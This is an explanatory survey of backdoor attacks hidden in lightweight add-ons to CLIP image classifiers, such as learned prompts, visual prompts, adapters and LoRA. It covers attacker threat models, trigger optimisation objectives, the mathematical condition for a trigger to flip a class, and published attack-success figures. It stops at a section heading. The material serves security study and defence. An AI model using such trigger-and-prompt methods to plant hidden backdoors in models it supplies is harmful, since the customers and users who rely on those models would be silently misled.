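# Backdoors planted through prompt learning and lightweight adaptation of CLIP models

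## CLIP, its lightweight adaptation, and backdoors

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that classifies images by comparing them with text. Given a photograph and a list of class names, it scores how well the photograph matches each name. OpenAI published the weights in 2021, and many image classifiers now start from them. Users who need more accuracy on a particular task, such as telling aircraft models apart, often freeze those weights and train a much smaller add-on, for instance a handful of learned vectors that replace words in the text prompt. The frozen CLIP model is called the base model.

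A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. The first backdoors in CLIP were in the large model itself. Researchers have since planted them in small add-ons, without changing any of the base model's weights. These add-ons can change the model's answer because they intervene in CLIP's scoring rule, each kind at a different point.

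### The scoring rule

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. Both encoders produce features of the same length, so an image and a sentence can be compared directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the similarity of every image to its own text and lowering its similarity to all the other texts in the batch.

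Classification reuses this matching skill. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder turns the sentence for class $i$ into text features $w_i$. The image encoder $f$ turns the image $x$ into image features $f(x)$. The probability of class $i$ is then

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),w_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),w_j)/\tau\big)}$$

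where $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ stretches the differences between similarities, and the rest of the formula, the softmax, converts the stretched values into probabilities that sum to one. Training set the temperature along with everything else. It began at 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ can never fall below 0.01.

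Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and an image has similarity 0.28 to "dog", 0.25 to "wolf" and 0.22 to "cat". Dividing by $\tau$ gives 28, 25 and 22, which the softmax turns into about 95% for dog, 5% for wolf and 0.2% for cat. If the similarity to "wolf" rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and the other two stay the same, wolf gets about 88% and dog falls to 12%. At this temperature, raising a class's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its odds against any other class by $e$, roughly 2.7. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the original similarities would give a much flatter 48%, 31% and 20%.

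The temperature affects how decisive the result is, but which class wins depends only on the similarities. In the example, "wolf" wins once its similarity passes 0.28, an increase of just over 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A small change in either the image or the text features is therefore enough to flip a decision, and both benign adaptation and backdoor attacks exploit this.

Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as a network that writes the weights of a linear classifier, one row per class, which is then applied to the image features. Changing the sentences that describe the classes therefore changes the classifier. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, the template "A photo of a {label}." gave 1.3 points more accuracy than the bare class name. The effect can be larger and harder to predict. Zhou, Yang and colleagues report in *Learning to Prompt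 for Vision-Language Models* (2021) that putting "a" before the class name added more than 5 points on Caltech101, another set of object photographs.

### Adapting a frozen CLIP

Retraining the whole model on a small dataset usually works poorly. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 58% to 18%. The methods below all keep the encoders' original weights and add something to them, but they differ in where the addition enters the scoring rule.

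**Fixed prompts.** A text encoder works on vectors, 512 numbers for each word or word fragment in CLIP's case, and the vectors need not correspond to real words. CoOp (Context Optimization), the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in the same paper, keeps the class name and learns everything around it. The prompt for class $i$ becomes

$$t_i=[v_1,v_2,\ldots,v_M,c_i]$$

where $c_i$ stands for the class name and $v_1$ to $v_M$ are the context vectors, normally the same for all classes. Training compares predictions with the correct labels, passes the error back through the frozen text encoder and adjusts only the context vectors. With 16 images per class, accuracy over 11 datasets rose by about 15 points on average over hand-written prompts. The learned prompt is close to unreadable, though. Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest vocabulary word to each vector, and for a dataset of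 pet breeds they found "fluffy" and "paw" but also "tosc". Once trained, the vectors are the same for every image, which makes this a fixed prompt.

**Image-conditioned prompts.** CoOp's gains do not carry over well to classes it was not trained on. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split the classes of each dataset in half and trained on one half. CoOp averaged 82.7% on these seen classes and 63.2% on the unseen ones, where plain CLIP with hand-written prompts reached 74.2%. Their remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small two-layer network $h_\theta$, the context generator, which reads the image features and outputs a correction to every context vector:

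$$v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(f(x))$$

Accuracy on unseen classes rose to 71.7%, still short of plain CLIP, while accuracy on seen classes fell by about two points. Because the prompt now depends on the image, a change to the image can alter both the image and text features used in the cosine similarity. The design is also slow, since the text encoder must process all the class prompts separately for each image. *MSGCoOp* (2025), a more recent prompt-learning method, still traces the field back to these two designs.

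**Visual prompts.** The addition can enter on the image side instead. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, learned a single pattern of pixels $v_\phi$ and added it to every image before the image encoder, so that CLIP scores

$$f(x+v_\phi)$$

in place of $f(x)$. The pattern that worked best was a border 30 pixels wide. Average accuracy over 12 datasets went from 54.2% to 78.2%, but the gain was very uneven: house numbers rose from 5.1% to 88.4%, while food and pet photographs lost about a point each. The paper itself points out that the technique matches an existing attack, adversarial reprogramming, in which one perturbation makes a model do a task of the attacker's choosing.

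A visual prompt can also enter further in. A vision transformer, one of the two architectures CLIP uses for its image encoder, cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector, or token. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, inserted extra learned tokens $P$ alongside the patch tokens $E_0$ and the summary token $x_0$ that the model uses for classification:

$$[x_1,Z_1,E_1]=L_1([x_0,P,E_0])$$

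$L_1$ is the first layer of the encoder, and $Z_1$ is that layer's output for the learned tokens. The "deep" version supplies new tokens at every layer. Jia and colleagues ran their main tests on encoders trained with ImageNet labels and also trained a new classification layer, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about CLIP. The deep version appears to be harder to use on vision-language models, where *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) reports that its training becomes unstable and sensitive to settings. Newer variants generate the tokens from the image, much as CoCoOp does for text. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) lists ViaPT as one of these.

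**Adapters.** CLIP-Adapter leaves both the image and the prompt as they are and changes the features that come out of the encoder. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, pass the image features $f$ through two small trained layers and mix the result with the original:

$$f^{*}=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(fW_1)W_2+(1-\alpha)f$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new features. At $\alpha=0$ the classifier is plain CLIP. The same construction works on the text features, but the default version adapts only the image features.

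Tip-Adapter gets by without training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, run each labelled image through the image encoder once and store its features as a "key" next to its label. A new image then receives a score from two sources:

$$\text{scores}=\alpha\,\exp\!\big(-\beta(1-fF^{\top})\big)L+fW^{\top}$$

The rows of $F$ are the stored features, $L$ holds their labels, and $W$ holds the text features of the classes. The second term is the ordinary CLIP score before the softmax. In the first term, each stored image adds weight to its own label, and $\beta$ controls how fast that weight falls as similarity drops. With $\beta=5$, a stored image at similarity 0.9 adds about 0.61 and one at similarity 0.5 adds about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues observe that this is a two-layer adapter whose weights come directly from the labelled images. A trained variant, Tip-Adapter-F, adjusts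 the stored features and keeps the labels fixed.

**Low-rank updates.** LoRA (low-rank adaptation) works inside the encoders. For a chosen weight matrix $W$ it leaves $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

For a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix $W$, $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small. A provider can distribute $B$ and $A$ as a separate file. Since $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, the provider can also add it to $W$ permanently and deliver a single set of weights, which leaves the user without the original base model.

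The table gives the size of each add-on and the labelled images used with it. Where a paper states only dimensions, the size given is their product.

| Add-on | Trained numbers | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp (Zhou and colleagues) | 8,192 with the default 16 context vectors; 2,048 with 4 | 1 to 16 per class |
| CoCoOp (Zhou and colleagues) | 34,816 with 4 context vectors | 16 per class |
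| Pixel visual prompt (Bahng and colleagues) | 69,840 for a 30-pixel border on a 224 × 224 image | each dataset's training set |
| Token visual prompt (Jia and colleagues) | 38,400 for 50 tokens at the first layer; 460,800 for 50 at each of 12 layers; classification layer extra | 1,000 per task on one of two benchmarks |
| CLIP-Adapter (Gao and colleagues) | 524,288 | 1 to 16 per class |
| Tip-Adapter (Zhang and colleagues) | none; Tip-Adapter-F trains all stored keys | 1 to 16 per class |
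| LoRA | $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ per matrix, e.g. 6,144 for rank 4 on a 768 × 768 matrix | no number fixed by the method |

The version of CLIP that Zhou and colleagues used for CoCoOp has about 150 million parameters, so CoCoOp's add-on is roughly 0.02% of the model's size. Tip-Adapter-F's add-on is much larger than the others. With 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it stores 16,000 keys. If each key has 1,024 numbers, the feature length in CLIP-Adapter's experiments, the keys contain over 16 million numbers in total.

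Lightweight adaptation is also fast. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on that same ImageNet task with a single consumer graphics card. CoOp took 14 hours and 40 minutes and reached 62.95% accuracy, CLIP-Adapter took 50 minutes and reached 63.59%, and Tip-Adapter-F took 5 minutes and reached 65.51%, against 60.33% for CLIP without adaptation. The team was comparing its own method, Tip-Adapter-F, with its rivals, and the ranking may well differ elsewhere. But all three methods needed only minutes to hours on one card, with 16,000 labelled images.

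### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored classifier is meant to give the right class on ordinary images and the attacker's target class on any image that carries the trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its attack with a photograph of a dog, which the model classifies as "dog" without the trigger and as "cat" with it. Triggers range from a visible square in one corner to faint noise over the whole image. Many attackers also want the trigger to be hard for people to notice, but a backdoor does not require this.

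Each goal has its own measure. Write $F$ for the classifier, $T(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger applied, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class. Over $N$ test images,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[F(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[F(T(x_i))=t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. ASR stands for attack success rate. Neither number means much alone. A broken classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an ASR of 100%, and its clean accuracy gives it away at once.

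Both measures also need a baseline. The baseline for ASR is not always zero, because some test images may already belong to the target class. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced several CLIP backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With both encoders clean, the model assigned about 10% of the test images to the target class, presumably mostly images that belonged there. With the encoders from one of the backdoored models, it assigned 99.98% of them to that class.

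The natural baseline for an add-on's clean accuracy is an add-on of the same type trained without a backdoor. Bai and colleagues aimed for backdoored prompts that beat plain CLIP and come close to the best backdoor-free prompt learning, since otherwise no customer would want them. Comparing an add-on only with plain CLIP can mislead. CoOp scores 11 points lower than plain CLIP on unseen classes even without an attack, so a drop there is not a sign of tampering. An add-on that improves on plain CLIP by ten points may also still carry a backdoor.

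Earlier attacks on CLIP altered its encoders. Carlini and Terzis poisoned CLIP's training data. BadEncoder fine-tuned the image encoder of an already trained model to plant a backdoor, which, as Bai and colleagues stress, required a large amount of extra data. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, trained a backdoor into CLIP with a trigger designed to resist detection and later fine-tuning on clean data. Xiang and colleagues traced the backdoor in all three attacks to the image encoder by swapping poisoned and clean encoders. A poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder still sent over 99.9% of triggered images to the target class, while a clean image encoder with a poisoned text encoder reduced the rate to about 10%. The attack of Bai and colleagues, also called BadCLIP, leaves both encoders as OpenAI published them and puts the backdoor in an image-conditioned prompt. In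 the same audit, it worked only when both the malicious prompt and the trigger were present; with either one missing, the rate was again about 10%. The two BadCLIP papers are independent, parallel work, so references to them need the authors' names.

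## Why attackers target the adaptation stage

An attacker needs some influence over an add-on's training to hide a backdoor in it. Research on these attacks assumes one of four attackers: a company that tunes CLIP for customers, a stranger who publishes add-ons, someone who adds malicious images to the training data, or a participant in training shared by several organisations.

### The assumed attackers

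Researchers usually treat the adaptation provider, the company that tunes the model, as the attacker. Bai and colleagues assume that a customer buys prompt learning from a malicious provider that knows the base model completely and has 16 labelled images per class. Complete knowledge of the model is a mild assumption when the weights are public. The provider may not have images from the customer's task, so Bai and colleagues also test an attacker who has only other classes from the same dataset, a different dataset, or images in a different style.

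*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more trusting customer, who sends the provider its private data and gets tuned weights back. It calls the provider "semi-honest" because the provider carries out the agreed tuning procedure but plants a backdoor while doing so. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that takes the customer's data and returns only a visual prompt, which the customer applies to its own copy of a public model. The provider never handles the base model, but it chooses the prompt's shape, position and contents.

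A provider that also runs the finished model can switch a backdoor on and off. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies a cloud service whose customers send in images and get answers back. The provider attaches one extra learned token to activate the backdoor and removes it to deactivate the backdoor. With the token attached, the model assigned an average of 97.90% of triggered images to the target class. Without it, the model classified triggered images correctly, so a customer who tested it then would find nothing wrong. These experiments used vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21K, a large labelled image collection, and not CLIP.

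An attacker who publishes ready-made add-ons never deals with the victim. In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who uploads a small prompt-generating network to a public model-sharing site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as an "accuracy-booster". The attack relies on developers installing it for the accuracy without doing a security audit. Here too, the base model was a vision transformer other than CLIP.

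An attacker who can only tamper with data has much less control. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) assumes an attacker who poisons a small fraction of the training or fine-tuning images and has no access to the model afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested this attacker against CLIP prompt tuning. Huang and colleagues come close, since their main attack stamps a fixed black-and-white patch on 5% of the training images and relabels them, which an outsider could also do. But their training objective, as written, gives the poisoned images as much total weight as the clean ones, which an outsider could not arrange. Poisoned images are also easier to find in a small training set. With ten classes of 16 images each, 5% is eight images, and anyone who looked through all 160 could spot the wrong labels.

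In federated learning, each participant trains a prompt on its own images and a server combines the results. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) places one malicious participant among 20. This participant knows the base model and, like the others, sends the server only prompt parameters. *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) allows a small group of attackers to coordinate and assumes that the server combines the prompts without inspecting them.

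| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning service | all training of the add-on | the base model; the customer's data or a substitute | a tuned model, or only the add-on |
| Hosting service | training and the running model | the base model and the customer's data | answers to the images it sends |
| Publisher | training and the advertised purpose | the base model the add-on fits | a file to download |
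| Data poisoner | a small share of the training images | nothing about the model after training | a model that someone else trained |
| Participant in shared training | its own images and prompt updates | the base model and the training objective | the combined prompt, as do all participants |

### Fewer images

The best-documented advantage of attacking at this stage is that it takes little data. Bai and colleagues compared their BadCLIP with BadEncoder, which retrains CLIP's image encoder on extra unlabelled images and then fits a classifier to the customer's task. The test used STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 16 labelled images per class and "truck" as the target. The team varied the number and source of BadEncoder's extra images.

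| Attack | Extra images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50,000 from STL10 | 94.83% | 99.96% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from STL10 | 94.74% | 92.47% |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 from STL10 | 94.01% | 17.39% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 house-number photographs | 91.33% | 11.45% |
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP | none | 95.13% | 98.57% |

With ten classes, the baseline attack success rate (ASR) is about 10%, so an ASR of 11% means the attack failed, and 17% is not much better. BadEncoder needs thousands of extra images that resemble the customer's. A tuning service that has only 160 images from its customer would have to find the rest elsewhere.

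The team that developed the winning attack made this comparison, which covers only one dataset and one target class. It also compares unlabelled images with labelled ones, which are far harder to collect. Still, the gap is wide, and other results from the same paper are consistent with it. With one labelled image per class, ASR was 88% on Caltech101, 95% on a set of human actions and 98% on a set of car models. With four images per class, all three were above 98%. Clean accuracy on Caltech101 also rose with more data, from 91.1% with one image per class to 95.6% with 16.

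### Computing power and access to pretraining

There is weaker evidence that the attack takes little compute. Bai and colleagues report neither training time nor hardware. They trained the trigger alone for three epochs, or passes over the data, and then the trigger and context generator together for ten. During joint training, each image goes through the model twice, once clean and once with the trigger. Adjusting the trigger also requires passing the error back through the image encoder, which ordinary CoCoOp training can skip. An epoch of joint training should therefore take at least twice as much compute as an epoch of ordinary CoCoOp training, which is already slow. Training can thus be slow even though the add-on is tiny. It still takes far less compute than pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs, and if the attacker is a tuning service, a customer pays for the legitimate part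 of the training.

Attackers at this stage also need no access to CLIP's pretraining data. Bai and colleagues treat that access as a serious obstacle for earlier attacks, but it may be less serious than it sounds. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) cites researchers who gained control of a fraction of LAION-400M or Coyo-700M, two collections of captioned web images, at low cost. *Semantic Shield* (2024) cites Carlini and Terzis for a successful attack with three poisoned samples in three million. That figure seems to be for getting one particular image misclassified, which is much easier than planting a backdoor that works on any image. For backdoors, Bai and colleagues cite a result from the same work in which 1,500 poisoned samples gave an ASR below 80%, though they concede that they cannot fairly compare it with their own attack.

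Attackers may target the adaptation stage more because of timing than because of access. Poisoned web data can only affect models trained on it later, so nobody can now poison the data behind the CLIP weights that OpenAI has already published. An attacker who wants to reach users of those exact weights has to plant the backdoor in something added afterwards, or persuade users to accept an altered copy.

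### An add-on worth installing

A backdoored add-on spreads only if people want it, and it can improve accuracy on the task it was made for. Averaged over 11 datasets, Bai et al.'s BadCLIP reached 79.55% clean accuracy on seen classes, against 69.34% for plain CLIP. CoCoOp without a backdoor reached 80.47%, so the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than a point. In Huang and colleagues' test of CLIP with a visual prompt on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.95% with the backdoor and 92.94% without it, and the attack success rate was 99.99%. Liu and colleagues' add-on raised the accuracy of its vision transformer from 86.16% to 91.44%, with an attack success rate of 100%.

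On unseen classes, however, Bai et al.'s BadCLIP averaged 69.86% accuracy, more than four points below plain CLIP. More than half of that drop comes from prompt learning itself, since CoCoOp without a backdoor also loses accuracy on unseen classes. But on unseen pet breeds, the backdoored prompt scored 84.03%, while clean CoCoOp scored 97.69%. A customer who compared the two would have good reason to reject the backdoored prompt, even without suspecting an attack.

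The need for an accuracy gain also limits the last claimed advantage, that many users can adopt the same malicious add-on. Bai and colleagues trained a backdoored prompt on ImageNet and applied it to ten other datasets. The backdoor carried over almost perfectly, with an average ASR of 99.98%. But clean accuracy averaged 65.31%, only 0.3 points above plain CLIP's 65.02%, which gives users little reason to download the prompt for a new task. A publisher does better to train the prompt directly for a popular task, but then the victims are mostly people with that task.

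Reuse also has a technical limit, because the malicious add-on has to stay in use. Xiang and colleagues found that Bai et al.'s BadCLIP needs both the malicious prompt and the trigger. When they tested the attacked model on standard image-text retrieval, where a system ranks images and texts by how well they match, the attack succeeded in 0.1% of cases. Bai and colleagues had reported 98.3% on retrieval, but with a malicious prompt trained for that purpose. One result in Xiang and colleagues' audit does not fit this account. They report full success when a later system reuses only the image features, although the image encoder is unaltered and the trigger alone never worked in their earlier test.

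### Objections to the threat

**A dishonest provider has other ways to cheat.** This objection is strongest for a hosting service. A company that runs the model can overwrite any answer with a line of ordinary code, and Yang and colleagues' threat model gives no reason to train a special token instead. A provider that only hands over the model has to build any later misbehavior into the files, but it could still do so by altering the encoders. Jindal and colleagues answer that existing detectors look for damaged encoders and would miss a backdoor confined to the prompt. This answer is strongest when the customer checks the base model or supplies its own, as in Huang and colleagues' scenario. If the customer accepts a complete model unchecked, the provider has little reason to confine the backdoor to the add-on, except perhaps that doing so takes less data.

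Bai and colleagues also consider planting a backdoor in a small classifier on top of CLIP's image features. They acknowledge that this also works with limited data, but they say the classifier covers only a fixed list of classes, whereas a malicious prompt still works when the customer adds new ones.

**The attacker needs a way to get the trigger into the input.** Bai and colleagues use faint noise over the entire image, changing no pixel by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Someone uploading image files can add this noise easily, but someone walking past a camera cannot, and the two applications that Jindal and colleagues mention, wildlife monitoring and automated access control, both rely on cameras. A visible patch like Huang and colleagues' would be easier to print and carry, but also easier to notice. Yang and colleagues state that their provider cannot control the images users send,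 which leaves open who would add the trigger. Presumably, the attacker or an accomplice also supplies some of the images the system classifies. They can do this with an upload filter, but are much less likely to be able to with a hospital's scans.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) removes the need to edit images by using a backdoor that responds to concepts already in a photograph. The attacker plants it by relabelling training images that contain those concepts. This answers the objection, but the attacker must control the whole of training. The backdoor is also triggered by innocent photographs that happen to contain the concept, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose it. The attack targets CLIP-based classifiers in general, so it does not show that a learned prompt could carry such a backdoor.

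The customer could do the tuning. If 16 images per class are enough for the attacker, they are enough for the customer too, and the fastest adapter trains in minutes on one graphics card, even for ImageNet. Jindal and colleagues reply that many organisations lack the data, computing power or expertise, and Huang and colleagues make a similar case for non-experts. Lack of expertise is the most convincing of these reasons. Lack of data is a poor reason to hire a provider who works from the customer's own data, and most few-shot tasks are far smaller than ImageNet, so they need less computing power. The case for outsourcing is better for visual prompts, which Huang and colleagues trained on full datasets rather than a few images per class.

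Users who tune a model themselves avoid malicious tuning services and publishers, but they are still exposed to poisoned training images and compromised base models. *BadBone* (2026) describes a supplier who plants a backdoor in the base model and leaves customers to train their own visual prompts. The supplier designs the backdoor to activate only after a customer has trained a prompt and when an image carries the trigger, so testing the base model alone should not activate it.

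### How add-ons change hands

All of this assumes that people get their CLIP add-ons from strangers, as they do with language models at least. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that users have uploaded hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters to public hubs such as Hugging Face, and that people often merge them into a model after at most a quick check. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) notes that large base models, by contrast, usually come from well-known sources, and warns that one malicious adapter could spread quickly. CLIP add-ons are just as small and easy to share, but we can't infer from this how many people share them.

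There is little evidence about how exposed CLIP users are to these attacks in practice. Jindal and colleagues write that organisations increasingly outsource this kind of tuning but give no figures. Huang and colleagues call their visual prompt service "promising", which suggests that it is not yet established. Liu and colleagues consider their scenario highly realistic because developers in general often install unaudited modules from third parties. In their threat models, none of these teams, nor those of Bai and Yang, names a company that sells tuned CLIP prompts, counts the CLIP add-ons on any hub or cites a real attack. Their experiments establish that a malicious provider could plant a backdoor, but not how many customers are exposed to such a provider or whether anyone has tried this outside a laboratory.

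## Backdoors in fixed text prompts

A fixed prompt, the kind that CoOp learns, gives an attacker little to modify because it consists of only a few thousand numbers that stay the same for every image. Bai and colleagues found that such a prompt can still carry a backdoor, but the backdoor worked only on images from the classes used in training.

### Forerunners in language models

Researchers first put backdoors into learned prompts for language models. In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) assume a malicious tuning service much like the one in the CLIP papers, but with labelled sentences instead of images. They used 16 training sentences per class and found that existing attacks worked poorly with so few. Adding enough poisoned sentences to make the backdoor reliable also lowered clean accuracy.

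To find trigger words, BadPrompt samples word combinations from training sentences of the attacker's target class. It keeps the combinations that a clean model links most strongly to the target label and drops those that resemble sentences with other labels. It then picks a trigger for each sentence from the remaining candidates, and 20 candidates were enough.

The training objective of Cai and colleagues, as written, adjusts the language model's weights along with the prompt. Their results therefore do not establish that a prompt alone can hold a backdoor, although they present the method as an attack on the prompt. Poisoned Prompt Tuning (PPT), by Du and colleagues, is a closer precedent. The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) describes PPT as training a soft prompt, meaning learned vectors in place of words, to link the trigger word "cf" to a target label.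 Another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), notes that the attack needs enough prompt tokens to be effective when the trigger varies from one input to the next.

In these attacks, the language model processes the learned prompt and the trigger word as one sequence, so its layers can combine them. The prompt can therefore act like a conditional instruction, such as "if 'cf' appears, answer 'positive'". A fixed prompt in CLIP lacks this advantage because the prompt goes into the text encoder and the trigger goes into the image encoder. CLIP compares the two encoders' outputs only at the end, using cosine similarity, after the prompt's contribution is already fixed.

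### The condition for success

Write $V$ for the trained context vectors, $c_i$ for the name of class $i$ and $g$ for the text encoder. Scaled to length 1, the text feature of class $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{g([V,c_i])}{\lVert g([V,c_i])\rVert}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the image, so each class has exactly one text feature. A user could compute these features once and never run the text encoder again. If $u(x)$ is the image feature $f(x)$, also scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity between the image and the class is $u(x)\cdot w_i$.

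Take an image of class $y$ that the model classifies correctly, and let $t$ be the target class. The clean margin $m$ is the true class's lead over the target, and $\Delta$ is the shift that the trigger $\delta$ causes in the image feature:

$$m=u(x)\cdot(w_y-w_t),\qquad \Delta=u(x+\delta)-u(x)$$

With the trigger present, the target's lead over the true class is

$$u(x+\delta)\cdot(w_t-w_y)=\Delta\cdot(w_t-w_y)-m$$

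The target therefore overtakes the true class when

$$\Delta\cdot(w_t-w_y)>m$$

The part of the shift that points from the true class's text feature towards the target's must outweigh the clean margin. *SABRE-FL* (2025), which studies backdoors in shared prompt training, describes the same outcome as an image feature that ends up closer to the target's text feature than to the true label's. With more than two classes, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The target must also score higher than every other class $j$, so the same inequality must hold with $w_j$ in place of $w_y$ and class $j$'s lead over the target in place of $m$. Otherwise, the trigger may make the model misclassify the image as a class other than the target.

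In the earlier example of a dog photograph, the similarity to "dog" was 0.03 higher than the similarity to "wolf", so the margin is 0.03 if "wolf" is the target. If the two text features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their difference has length $\sqrt{2-2\times0.8}\approx0.63$, and the image feature must move by $0.03/0.63\approx0.047$ along the direction of that difference. If the trigger pushes it in exactly the right direction, a turn of less than 3 degrees is enough. A random direction in the 512-dimensional feature space used here typically has only about 4% of its length along any given line, so a trigger that pushed in a random direction would have to turn the image feature by more than 45 degrees.

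The attacker can train both factors in the product, since the trigger determines $\Delta$ and the context vectors determine the text features. But the same text features must also classify clean images. If the attacker moved the text feature for "wolf" closer to all images, the model would also classify clean photographs of dogs as wolves. The attacker therefore needs a direction that separates triggered images from clean ones.

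Suppose the trigger shifts every image feature by 0.1 along a direction $d$, and the target class's text feature extends 0.4 further along $d$ than those of the other classes. The trigger then raises the target's relative score by $0.1\times0.4=0.04$, which exceeds the margin of 0.03. If clean images differ from their average by only 0.02 along $d$, the difference in text features changes their relative scores by at most 0.008, and few of them change class. If they differ by as much as 0.1, the target's relative score also rises by 0.04 for some clean images, and clean accuracy falls.

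The attacker also cannot set each class's text feature independently, because all classes share the same context vectors. Changing those vectors to raise the target's component along $d$ also changes the text encoder's input for every other class. The difference between the target and the other classes must come from how the encoder combines the shared vectors with each class name.

### Bai and colleagues' test

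Bai and colleagues tested a fixed prompt as a baseline for their main attack, which uses image-conditioned prompts. They call it a "trigger-agnostic" prompt because the trigger cannot change it. Written for a fixed prompt, their training objective is

$$\min_{V,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The first term is small when the model assigns triggered images to the target class, the second is small when it assigns clean images to their own class, and the two have equal weight. The noise limit $\epsilon$ and the other settings, including four context vectors, were the same as in the main attack. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, with clean CoOp and plain CLIP for comparison.

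| Prompt | Clean accuracy, seen | ASR, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with backdoor | 76.19% | 95.31% | 62.73% | 2.21% |
| Fixed, no backdoor (CoOp) | 82.69% | – | 63.22% | – |
| Hand-written (plain CLIP) | 69.34% | – | 74.22% | – |

On seen classes the attack mostly succeeds, and the customer still gets almost 7 points more accuracy than from plain CLIP. But clean accuracy is 6.5 points below CoOp's, whereas the image-conditioned attack's was less than a point below clean CoCoOp's. One would expect this larger drop if a single set of text features has to serve both clean and triggered images. However, some of the gap may come from differences in training, because Bai and colleagues ran CoOp with the settings from its original paper and report no clean fixed prompt trained with the attack's settings.

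It is also unclear how much of the 95% is due to the prompt. The condition for success does not require malicious text features, so a trigger that shifts image features far enough in the right direction would also work with a clean prompt. It would then be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Testing the trained trigger with a clean fixed prompt would help settle this, but Bai and colleagues do not report such a test.

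On unseen classes, the attack's success rate falls to an average of 2.21% across 11 datasets. The rate on any single dataset therefore cannot have been higher than about 24%, so the attack must have failed on all of them, including the easy ones.

### Which class counts as the target

How to interpret that 2.21% depends on which target the test used. An attacker might train a prompt with "wolf" as the target, then test it on photographs of foxes and bears. The test could keep "wolf" among the possible answers, or it could use "fox" or "bear" as the target instead. In the second case, it would be unsurprising for the attack to fail, since training never involved the new target.

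Bai and colleagues write that they take the first class of the training set as the target and "use it during validation under transfer settings". This suggests that the trained class remains the target. However, images can be assigned to that class only if its name is added to the list of unseen classes, and they do not say that they add it. Neither their supplement nor the instructions for their code, which list a separate script for unseen classes, define the target further. Jindal and colleagues, who follow Bai and colleagues in splitting the classes, state that in their own tests they add the seen target class to the unseen set to measure ASR.

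The image-conditioned attack's average ASR of 99.02% on unseen classes also supports this reading. CLIP scores classes by name, regardless of their order, so a prompt trained to favour the first seen class would not favour an unseen class just because it is listed first. A rate of 99% makes sense only if the trained class was still the target. Since the fixed-prompt test otherwise used the same settings, it presumably used the same target.

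If the test included images that already belonged to the target class, a trigger with no effect would produce an average of roughly 2.21%. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has only five unseen classes, so about a fifth of its test images would already belong to the target class. These images alone could add almost two points to the average.

### Why the backdoor does not carry over

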